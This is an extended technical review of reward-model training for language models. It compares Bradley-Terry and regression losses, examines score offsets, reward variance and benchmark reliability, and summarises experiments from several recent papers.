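Reinforcement learning is also safe when it compares each response with others to the same prompt. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of responses and converts the rewards $R_i$ into

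$$\tilde{R}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) uses this formula to train robots. The offset appears in both $R_i$ and $\mu$, so it cancels. It also cancels with a leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the others.

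Without a good baseline, a constant offset in the rewards leaves the average update correct but makes individual updates noisy. Suppose a policy gives responses A and B a probability of one half each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. A basic policy-gradient method samples one response, with reward $R$, and changes the log-odds of A by $0.5R$ if it drew A or by $-0.5R$ if it drew B (times a learning rate).

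| Rewards for A and B | Update after drawing A | Update after drawing B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 (offset of 10) | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 (mean subtracted) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the offset, the noise in the average falls to the size of the signal after about 440 samples. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models that reason about images, shows more generally that subtracting any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged, and that the variance is lowest when the baseline is the expected reward for that prompt.

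PPO instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, so the critic has to learn the offsets too. Wang and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry reward model to train the same 70-billion-parameter model with each kind of baseline. The model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a chatbot benchmark, with a leave-one-out baseline over four responses per prompt, and 58.6 with PPO. They suspect that the critic introduced bias and instability. Badly predicted offsets could have contributed, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

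Shifting the scores can change which responses pass a fixed threshold. Suppose a team wants to keep only good responses as examples for fine-tuning, and sets the threshold at 0.5. In the example above, it would keep both leap-year responses and one translation. After the shift by 3, it would keep neither leap-year response, although the reward model fits the labels equally well. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for this task, and say that Bradley-Terry scores can only support relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to a prompt.

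Comparing average scores on different sets of prompts fails for the same reason. If a chatbot's average reward is lower on medical questions than on recipes, a developer can't conclude that it is worse at medical questions. Comparing two chatbots on the same prompts is fine, since the offsets shift both averages equally.

Adding a prompt-only offset to each reward model's scores does not change how the sum of those scores ranks the responses to a prompt, because the sum of the offsets is also the same for every response. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which combines reward models to limit the damage from one model's mistake, points out that offsets can change the ranking if the scores are combined by taking the minimum or median. If one model scores A at 2 and B at 1, and another scores A at 0 and B at 3, the minimum is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding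 5 to both of the second model's scores makes the minimum 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins.

When scores from different reward models are simply added, a model whose scores span 36 points will dominate one whose scores span 4. Even on equal scales, a high score on one property can offset a low score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that beats a reference response 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness. Another response beats the reference 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The log-odds add up to 4.39 in both cases, so the sum treats the two responses as equally good.

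### Ways to fix the level

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists subtracting a running mean from the scores as a remedy. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) similarly rescaled its learned reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. That was enough to stabilise training within a game, but when thousands of prompts have different offsets, subtracting a single mean removes only what the offsets have in common.

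Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for each pair:

$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \eta\,(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2$$

with a small positive $\eta$. Moving both scores by the same amount changes their sum but not their gap, so a flexible model can satisfy the penalty without fitting the labels any worse. Scores of 2 and 0.6 would become 0.7 and −0.7. Different reward models then share roughly the same zero on each prompt, and a median across them makes sense. Zero is only the midpoint of the pair, though. Two excellent responses and two terrible ones would both be centred on zero, so this repair does not make thresholds or comparisons between prompts meaningful. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on pointwise labels, such as judgements of whether a summary is factual, need no adjustment before they are combined.

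Centring on a reference response gives zero a more useful meaning. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues subtract the score of a chosen response to the same prompt:

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt cancels the offset, and $\sigma$ of the difference is the predicted chance that the response would beat the reference. For harmlessness, one study used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, where a refusal is a poor standard, it sampled 64 responses per prompt and used them to estimate the 85th-percentile score. A threshold on the difference has a clear meaning, but only relative to the reference. The 85th percentile of a weak model's answers to a hard question may still be a bad answer. *RLPR* (2025) similarly takes a reward based on the probability of a known correct answer and subtracts the probability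 that the model gives this answer without any reasoning, so that easy questions don't earn high rewards by default.

Absolute labels can fix the level directly. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model that gives each response a mean reward and a standard deviation, which represents disagreement among people. Comparisons leave more undetermined in this model than in the Bradley-Terry model, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. They resolve this by asking whether each response is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one.

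If 93.3% of people put a response above a threshold at −1 and 30.9% put it above a threshold at 1, then under a Gaussian the low threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and the high one is 0.5 above it. The thresholds are 2 apart, so the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is 0.5. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the noise has a fixed size, so one threshold would be enough to find the mean.

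Fang and colleagues derived these labels from the scores of other reward models or from quality ratings, rather than collecting new labels from people. If the other reward model was trained on comparisons, its scores also have arbitrary offsets, which the new model will inherit. The method is more convincing when the labels come from judgements of single responses.

### Is the ranking enough?

If Sun and colleagues are right that a reward model only has to get the order of responses right, none of this matters much for improving a language model. They call the condition *order consistency*. For any two different prompt-response pairs, the learned reward $\hat r$ and the true reward $r$ must satisfy

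$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

As written, the condition also applies to pairs of responses to different prompts. Same-prompt comparisons can't guarantee that it holds for those pairs, because the offset can differ between prompts. Best-of-n only requires the condition to hold for responses to the same prompt.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that matches noisy labels often enough must match the true order. This guarantee is too weak to apply to real reward models. Even if the annotators are almost always right, a model must match over 98.4% of the labels before the result guarantees the correct order on more than half of the pairs. Meta's Llama 2 reward model matched 81% on the clearest pairs. The case for order consistency therefore depends on whether later steps use only the ranking.

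Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n. Under a KL penalty, a perfect ranking is not enough, because the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaling cancels any constant added to all of a prompt's scores, but the policy still depends on the gaps between them.

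Take three responses that the reference policy produces with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, and set $\beta = 1$. Two reward models rank them identically:

| Response | Reference policy | Scores, model 1 | Best policy, model 1 | Scores, model 2 | Best policy, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10% | 2 | 28% | 5 | 88% |
| Adequate | 60% | 1 | 61% | 1 | 10% |
| Poor | 30% | 0 | 11% | 0 | 2% |

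Best-of-n would choose the same response with either model, but after training with the KL penalty, one policy usually gives the adequate response and the other usually gives the excellent one. Adjusting $\beta$ cannot make the two policies match because it scales all the gaps by the same factor. The upper gap is equal to the lower one in model 1 but four times the lower one in model 2.

GRPO's rescaling doesn't remove the difference either. If a group contains one copy of each response, the normalised rewards are about 1.22, 0 and −1.22 under model 1, and about 1.39, −0.46 and −0.93 under model 2. GRPO therefore discourages the adequate response under model 2, but neither encourages nor discourages it under model 1.

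Wider gaps are not always better. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw Bradley-Terry scores and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10, although people would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. They replace the raw score with

$$u = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

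which is the log of the chance of beating the reference. The factor falls from 10 to 1.01. The order of the responses is exactly the same. In the earlier example with two properties, adding these transformed scores also favours the response that does well on both, by a factor of about 1.8.

They tested the transformation by training a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At the same distance from the starting policy, the transformed rewards gave higher win rates than the raw ones, as judged by two other language models. Both rewards ranked the responses to each prompt identically, so this is direct evidence that more than the ranking matters.

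The ranking also doesn't determine which transformation to use. *RLBFF* (2025) takes its reward from a model that answers "Yes" or "No", and uses the log-odds of "Yes" instead of the probability $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 then adds slightly more reward than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 (2.4 against 2.2). Under the log-sigmoid transformation, the first increase adds about a sixth as much as the second.

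### Accurate scores that barely vary

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor guide for reinforcement learning if it scores them almost the same. Razin and colleagues measure how much the scores vary with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over responses that the policy would give to a prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two such responses, so the prompt-only offset doesn't affect it. Accuracy doesn't reflect the sizes of these gaps because it depends only on their signs.

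When the variance of the reward is low, changing the probabilities of the responses hardly changes the expected reward, so the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient stays small for a while, which limits the speed of training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average initial variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly all the rankings wrong but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest.

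In the main experiment, an existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. Five Bradley-Terry models were trained on its preferences, with different shares of the training pairs coming from the policy's own responses. Another model, made by compressing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, was perfectly accurate but had low variance. All the models were put on a common scale, and each was then used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model.

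| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed model, which had perfect accuracy but deliberately low reward variance, raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models raised it more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. There were only a few reward models, and including the compressed one helped make the correlation with accuracy negative. An average of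 variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

Accuracy still matters, especially in longer runs. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy began to exploit their errors. In another experiment, which used public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. Which model worked best also depended on the policy, because a reward model may separate the typical responses of one policy well but hardly separate those of another at all.

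Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises their variance a hundredfold, but it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this scaling did not change the pattern. They suggest, but did not test, that a larger margin during reward-model training might help. If it did, that would be an argument for the margin loss that Meta dropped.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the sizes of the gaps between scores can matter even without a KL penalty, when the final optimum is the highest-scoring response. In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre response, training first concentrates the policy on that response and then stalls. Lowering the mediocre response's reward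 to −1 wrongly ranks it level with the bad responses, but the policy then learns the best response faster.

Shang and colleagues used this result to design an accuracy measure that doesn't count a ranking mistake if the worse response still scores below the policy's average for that prompt, because training generally won't make such a response more likely. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models of up to 3 billion parameters. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

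## Experiments that compare the two losses

Neither loss consistently outperforms the other in experiments. In the best-known comparison on chat data, regression on ratings did slightly better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A classifier of single responses beat Bradley-Terry in simulations with noisy labels, while pairwise training did better in robot control and on videos. Most of these results have more than one possible explanation, because researchers rarely change only the loss.

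### What a fair comparison needs

Two published reward models usually differ in base model, prompts, responses and labellers as well as in their loss, and any of these can matter more than the loss. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. Replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, with the best model of similar size improved results by up to 14%. The base model's earlier training matters about as much. A reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 on RewardBench, the standard test at the time, while one built on a version with supervised fine-tuning scored 84.2.

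Label quality can affect scores more than the choice of loss. Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that reward models based on Llama 3 70B scored at most 60% on RewardBench's hard chat questions after training on any of three older datasets, but above 80% after training on HelpSteer2. In their own experiments, scores for the different losses differ by at most 7 points on those questions and by 1.5 points overall.

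Some papers that compare "pointwise" and "pairwise" reward models do not compare losses. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on generating driving scenes, tests whether a reward model should see both images together or score them one at a time. It reports 95% test accuracy for the "pairwise" model, which sees both, and 91% for the "pointwise" model, which scores one at a time but is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, a pairwise loss.

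Wang and colleagues set three conditions for a matched comparison. Both models must learn from the same prompts and responses, each loss must get labels that people gave in the matching format, and the labels must be good enough for a difference to show. Under the second condition, the experiment compares regression on ratings with Bradley-Terry on pairwise comparisons, so the labels and the loss both change. A team that has yet to collect its data needs this experiment, but a team that already has labels needs one that keeps them fixed and varies only the loss, which may give a different answer.

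We would also want equal tuning for both losses, several runs with different random seeds, and a test that favours neither format. Such a test is hard to arrange. A test made up of comparisons by the same annotators favours the model trained on their comparisons.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (ICLR 2025) comes closest to meeting these conditions. Annotators rated both responses to each prompt and then compared them, so Wang and colleagues had both kinds of label for the same text. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model throughout, tried the same three learning rates for every loss, and tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

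RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A reward model passes a task if it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing gives 50%. The Chat category compares good answers with bad ones, Chat-Hard compares great answers with good ones, Safety compares refusals of unsafe requests with answers that comply, and Reasoning compares correct solutions in mathematics and code with incorrect ones. The overall score is the average accuracy over the four categories. It depends only on which response in each pair scores higher, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, and neither does the size of the gap between the two scores.

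| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then ordinary Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
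| Helpfulness regression, then margin loss | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with weight extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Helpfulness regression scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary Bradley-Terry, but only 0.3 points higher than the scaled loss, which gives strong preferences more weight. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither the label format nor the loss matters much, as long as training uses all the information in the labels. For comparisons, that includes how strongly the annotators preferred the winner.

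The margin loss uses the same strengths as the scaled loss but did no better than ordinary Bradley-Terry, so the way a loss uses the strengths must matter too. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators make more mistakes on pairs they find nearly equal, and the scaled loss gives those pairs the least weight. Part of its gain could therefore come from cleaner labels rather than from information about how much better the winner was. Weighting each pair by annotator agreement instead of strength would help separate these two explanations.

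Their tests of the filtering rules suggest that this kind of noise hurts performance. When they put back the 10% of samples on which annotators disagreed most, the model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used every annotation instead of the three closest, it fell to 92.3. These drops are about as large as the gain from the scaled loss.

#### Are the differences large enough to trust?

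If we treat the benchmark's tasks as a random sample, an overall score of 93 has a standard error of roughly half a point, most of which comes from the small Chat-Hard category. The difference between two models has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points, or less if they tend to fail on the same tasks. A lead of 0.3 is well within that range. It comes from about three more correct Chat-Hard tasks and ten more correct Safety tasks, partly offset by a few more failures elsewhere. The lead of 1.5 over ordinary Bradley-Terry is of borderline significance.

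This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs, which Wang and colleagues did not measure with repeated seeds. One of their checks may indicate its size. After submitting the paper, they learned that 42 of their prompts shared a seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt, often just a common opening such as a request to act as a novelist. They removed these prompts, about 0.4% of the data, and retrained the model that had scored 93.7. The new score was 93.3. Whether the drop came from removing the overlap or from chance, it is larger than the difference between regression and the scaled loss.

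The team used RewardBench both to choose their models and to grade them, which biases every score somewhat upward. They evaluated up to four checkpoints from each training run and reported the best. This treats the losses equally, but it makes small leads harder to interpret. The final step, weight extrapolation, moves the weights further in the direction that training with the scaled loss had moved them. The team tried nearly 30 values for the size of this extra move before choosing 1.52, and gained 0.4 points.

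The evidence for the scaled loss over ordinary Bradley-Terry is somewhat better, because the scaled loss scored higher twice, by 1.2 points from scratch and by 1.0 after regression. These results make a real advantage likely on this dataset, but they don't establish the broader claim that using preference strength matters more than the choice of loss, which is based on a handful of single runs.

The two setups also differed in training data and computation. Wang and colleagues trained the regression models for two passes over the ratings of all the HelpSteer2 responses. They trained the Bradley-Terry models for one pass over the comparisons that survived filtering, which cover two thirds of the prompts. They stopped at one pass because a second made these models overfit. Regression therefore took three times as much computation, 24 node-hours against 8. This is a fair comparison of each method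 at its best, but the regression models were trained on more responses.

#### Why the combination did best

The two-stage model scored 0.7 points higher than helpfulness regression. A further experiment suggests that the gain came from information in the new labels that the old ratings lacked, rather than from the pairwise loss alone. When Wang and colleagues converted the old ratings into comparisons and used these for the second stage, with the same scaled loss, the model scored 92.9, no better than regression alone. With the comparisons that people had made, it scored 93.7.

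The order of the stages also mattered. Starting from the scaled Bradley-Terry model and then training on ratings gave a score of 92.2, below the 93.0 from regression alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry scores, which were so far outside the range of the ratings that the second stage began with very large squared errors.

Ahrabian and colleagues combined ratings and comparisons differently. They trained regression models on HelpSteer2's ratings to predict five attributes of each response. To turn these into one score without a pairwise loss, they searched a grid of about four million weightings for the one that best ordered the validation pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference.

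### Twelve thousand runs with simulated labels

Sun and colleagues trained very small reward models, which let them do far more runs. They used Gemma 2B, a small language model, to convert every response into a fixed list of numbers, and trained only a three-layer network on top. Each run took less than half an hour on one processor core. They did over 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models, different amounts and qualities of labels, and five random seeds for each setting.

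Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley-Terry loss with their classifier of single responses, using the same network and settings for both, and also tried the classifier with decision trees. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with about 42,000 training prompts in each. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, the "golden" model, as the truth. To test each new reward model, they used it to choose the best of 500 responses to a prompt and measured how much the golden score improved. This is a better test than RewardBench for anyone who plans to use best-of-n, because it measures the quality of the response the user would get.

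#### Label noise

The simulated annotators chose the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the golden model's reward gap between the two responses and $\beta$ sets how careful the annotators are. Six values of $\beta$ were tested, with error rates ranging from 38% at $\beta = 0.5$ to 5% at $\beta = 10$. With 40,000 labels, Bradley-Terry did better than the classifier when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Both methods got worse as errors increased, but the classifier declined less and overtook Bradley-Terry.

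Bradley-Terry's worse performance under these conditions is surprising because the simulated choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, apart from a constant factor in the rewards, so its loss was the statistically correct one for the data. Overfitting is one possible explanation. The Bradley-Terry network can keep widening the reward gap on a mislabelled pair, and Sun and colleagues did not tune the regularisation for either method. If overfitting is the cause, earlier stopping or a stronger penalty on the weights might have changed the ranking.

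Real error rates are probably often above 10%. Even in the simple tasks that Shah and colleagues used, people made mistakes in 6% to 40% of comparisons between two items. If the simulation's results carried over to real data, the classifier would be the better choice for much raw preference data, and Bradley-Terry for carefully filtered data. But human errors have patterns. For instance, annotators may share a liking for long or confident answers. Every error in the simulation depends only on the size of the reward gap, so it can't show how either loss performs when annotators share such a bias.

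#### Number of labels

The classifier also outperformed Bradley-Terry at every dataset size that Sun and colleagues tried, from 5,000 to 40,000 labels, and improved more steadily as labels were added. These runs used $\beta = 1$, the third-noisiest of the six levels, so the lead may be due to the same noise effect.

In other experiments, the pairwise loss did better. Han and colleagues' classifier of single responses was slightly less accurate than their Bradley-Terry model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, fitted squared-error losses to reward scores and found a clear advantage for the pairwise version once each training prompt had 64 or more labelled responses. More data can therefore favour either type of loss, depending on whether it means more prompts or more responses to each prompt, and on which pointwise and pairwise losses are compared.

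#### Pairs from different prompts

Pairing responses across prompts improved the results of all three kinds of model. Sun and colleagues then varied how much the two responses to each prompt differed. They generated ten responses per prompt and paired either the two in the middle of the golden ranking or the best with the worst. Same-prompt training on the middle two often failed to produce a useful reward model. Pairing across prompts helped greatly in that case but made little difference when the responses were the best and worst.

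The benefit therefore depended on how much the paired responses differed, whichever loss the team used. Two randomly chosen responses to a prompt were about as similar as the two middling ones, so ordinary preference data may also lack contrast. Sampling from several language models could increase the contrast between responses to the same prompt.

The study has many runs but tests a narrow setup. All the reward models were trained on the same frozen features, whereas developers normally train the whole network, and software, not people, produced the labels. Sun and colleagues did find broadly similar results on prompts from two more datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Their experiments are good evidence that a simple classifier is a serious alternative, but weaker evidence about which loss would work better with a 70-billion-parameter model and human labels.

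### Robots, games and videos

Christiano and colleagues made an early comparison of the two losses, based on how the trained agent behaved. Their main method trained a network on comparisons between short clips. The alternative trained the network to predict each clip's true total reward, using squared error. The comparisons in this experiment also came from the true reward, so neither version was trained on labels with human mistakes. They averaged results over five runs of 700 labels each in simulated robotics and three runs of 5,500 labels each in Atari games.

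Comparisons worked much better than total rewards in the robotics tasks, even though the totals contain strictly more information. Christiano and colleagues think this was because the scale of the rewards varied a great deal, which made the totals hard to predict. With squared error, a clip with an unusually large reward can dominate the update even when the network already ranks it correctly, whereas a comparison has a bounded effect on the gradient.

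In Atari the two methods often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better across games. Christiano and colleagues had clipped the Atari rewards, so the network mostly had to predict their sign, and the scale of the rewards was no longer a problem. Ratings on a 1-to-5 scale also can't vary by orders of magnitude, so the robotics result is stronger evidence about regression on unbounded targets than about regression on human ratings.

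*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two losses on human labels of generated videos. The researchers collected 108,000 videos from 12 generators and arranged them in 182,000 pairs, each with a shared prompt. Professional annotators judged which video in each pair was better, or called a tie, on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. They also scored each video from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on increasingly large portions of the data, using either squared error on the scores or the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons.

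Both models became more accurate as the data grew, but the Bradley-Terry model was more accurate at every data size. Liu and colleagues attribute its advantage to the comparison labels, since annotators could often pick a winner between two videos with identical scores. Collecting more ratings would not capture these preferences if annotators kept giving both videos the same score.

The test, however, used held-out comparisons, the format the Bradley-Terry model was trained on. A regression model could predict the scores perfectly and still fail on pairs where the scores tied. The comparisons also included each video more than three times on average, so they may have contained more information per video than the scores did. The experiment supports collecting comparisons for videos, but it doesn't show whether the pairwise loss would have helped with the same labels, because the labels and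 the loss changed together.

*Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) compares binary cross-entropy with Bradley-Terry for a video reward model and finds that average accuracy is only 0.2% higher with cross-entropy. The paper adopts cross-entropy partly because it does not require constructing pairs.

In mathematics, labels can come from search instead of people. Guan and colleagues (2025) built *rStar-Math*, a system in which a language model tries many continuations of a partial solution and uses the outcomes to estimate the value of each step. They paired high-value steps with low-value ones and trained a reward model for single steps with the Bradley-Terry loss. According to Lee and colleagues, this led to more accurate answers than regression on the values, and their own controlled search experiment also favoured pairwise training. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward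 Models* (2026) reports fewer false positives after pairwise training on identical data. But *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), which tried both approaches on labels from search, used a pointwise loss for its main results. Values estimated from a limited number of attempts are noisy, so the ranking of a very good step above a very bad one may be more reliable than either value. Careful human ratings have different errors, so pairwise training may not have the same advantage with them.

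### What a benchmark score is worth

Most of the chat results above depend on RewardBench, which by late 2024 no longer separated good models well. The top entries scored around 94, and some of their remaining errors reflected disagreement about the labels. Wang and colleagues' best model trailed another leading model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, by 5.7 points on Chat-Hard. The gap was at most 2.2 points on the parts of that category where people had supplied the correct answers, but between 10.8 and 19.2 points on the parts where GPT-4 had. The Skywork model's training data appears to include judgements by GPT-4, which would explain why it agreed with GPT-4 more often. Training on judgements from the model that labelled the benchmark can thus raise a score more than any change of loss in the table above.

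*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the successor to RewardBench. It uses new prompts from people, and in most of its categories the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small errors of content and ignore differences of style. Neither benchmark has a matched comparison of losses as well known as the one in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

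A harder test would still measure only the reward model, while developers care about the policy. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can choose the best response, which is also its role in best-of-n sampling, and Malik and colleagues found that the benchmark's scores correlated well with best-of-n results. The scores correlated less closely with results after PPO training, where high-scoring reward models could do poorly if they were built on a different base model from the policy.

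Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They trained the same policy by PPO with two reward models, one scoring 94.1 on RewardBench and an older one scoring 88.8. The policy scored 55.7 on Arena Hard before training, 58.6 after training with the better reward model, and 49.3 after training with the older one. The five-point difference in RewardBench accuracy thus affected the policy, but much less than replacing PPO with the leave-one-out method, which reached 85.0 with the better reward model.

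A lead of 0.3 or even 1.5 points on RewardBench is too small to predict which loss will produce the better chatbot. Razin and colleagues found that the early gain in true reward followed the spread of the reward model's scores more closely than their accuracy, and even Shang and colleagues' improved accuracy measure had a correlation below 0.4 with the gain. Finding out which loss is better for this purpose would require matched policy training with several seeds for each reward model, which none of the chat experiments above includes.

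### The losses in current use

Regression models led RewardBench at several points in 2024. Ahrabian and colleagues name two, ArmoRM and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Since then, prominent open reward models have mostly used pairwise losses. The Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which led several benchmarks at its release in July 2025, used the Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs. Its largest models have 8 billion parameters, compared with Nemotron's 340 billion. Its developers put most of their effort into selecting and checking the pairs.

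Video reward models have moved towards a version of Bradley-Terry that gives ties their own probability. Liu and colleagues used it for their released model, VideoReward, and *IsoVRBench* (2026) uses it to train two more models on 160,000 pairs made without human feedback.

The popularity of pairwise losses is only weak evidence that they work better, because most large public datasets contain comparisons. A developer who has 26 million pairs and no ratings has little reason to start with regression. Skywork's results show that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss can perform well with enough well-chosen data, but there is no equally large set of human ratings for testing a pointwise loss.

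## Models that read both responses together

A joint comparison model takes the prompt and both responses as one input and returns the probability that the first response is better, whereas a scalar reward model scores each response separately. In the studies below, joint models usually pick the better response a few percentage points more often than scalar models. But they can't score a single response, and their prediction can change with the order of the responses.

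### The two losses side by side

Nie and colleagues started both of their preference models, one scalar and one joint, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The scalar model's loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The joint model's loss is binary cross-entropy on the pair:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = -\big[t\log\sigma(s(x,y_0,y_1)) + (1-t)\log(1-\sigma(s(x,y_0,y_1)))\big]$$

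Here $t$ is 1 if the first response, $y_0$, is better and 0 if the second, $y_1$, is better. The network returns one number for the pair, $s$, the log-odds that the first response is better. The team puts the better response in a random position. If it always came first, $t$ would always be 1, and the model could reach a loss near zero by always predicting that the first response is better.

The two losses are identical when $s(x,y_0,y_1) = r(x,y_0) - r(x,y_1)$, so a joint model can in principle represent any scalar model. It can also learn functions that are not differences of scores. For three responses, $s(x,y_0,y_1) + s(x,y_1,y_2)$ need not equal $s(x,y_0,y_2)$, so the model can represent intransitive preferences. Swapping the two responses also need not flip the sign of $s$, so the predicted preference can depend on their order.

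Meta uses the scalar model's scores to guide reinforcement learning, but uses both models to estimate how often a new chatbot's responses beat the old one's. Nie and colleagues say this helps limit reward hacking and choose between versions more reliably. Reinforcement learning favours responses that the scalar model scores too highly, so that model's estimate for the new chatbot is biased. The joint model's estimate is a useful check because that model didn't supply the reward, but it isn't fully independent, since both models were trained on the same labels and may share the same biases.

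### How much direct comparison helps

Suppose two long solutions to a problem are identical except for a sign error in one line. A joint model can compare the two versions of that line, while a scalar model has to detect the error without the correct version in its input.

Three studies measured how often models pick the better response when they read one response at a time and when they read both together. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trained both types of model at ByteDance on 261,760 human comparisons. *ReinDriveGen* trained both types on pictures of vehicles. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to write an evaluation of one response and then score it, and also prompted the same models, without further training, to compare two responses.

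| Test | One at a time | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, familiar type of data | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, unfamiliar prompts | 70.9% | 74.4% |
| *ReinDriveGen*, vehicle images | 91% | 95% |
| Jian and colleagues, 8-billion model on RewardBench | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Jian and colleagues, 14-billion model on RewardBench | 87.2% | 89.7% |

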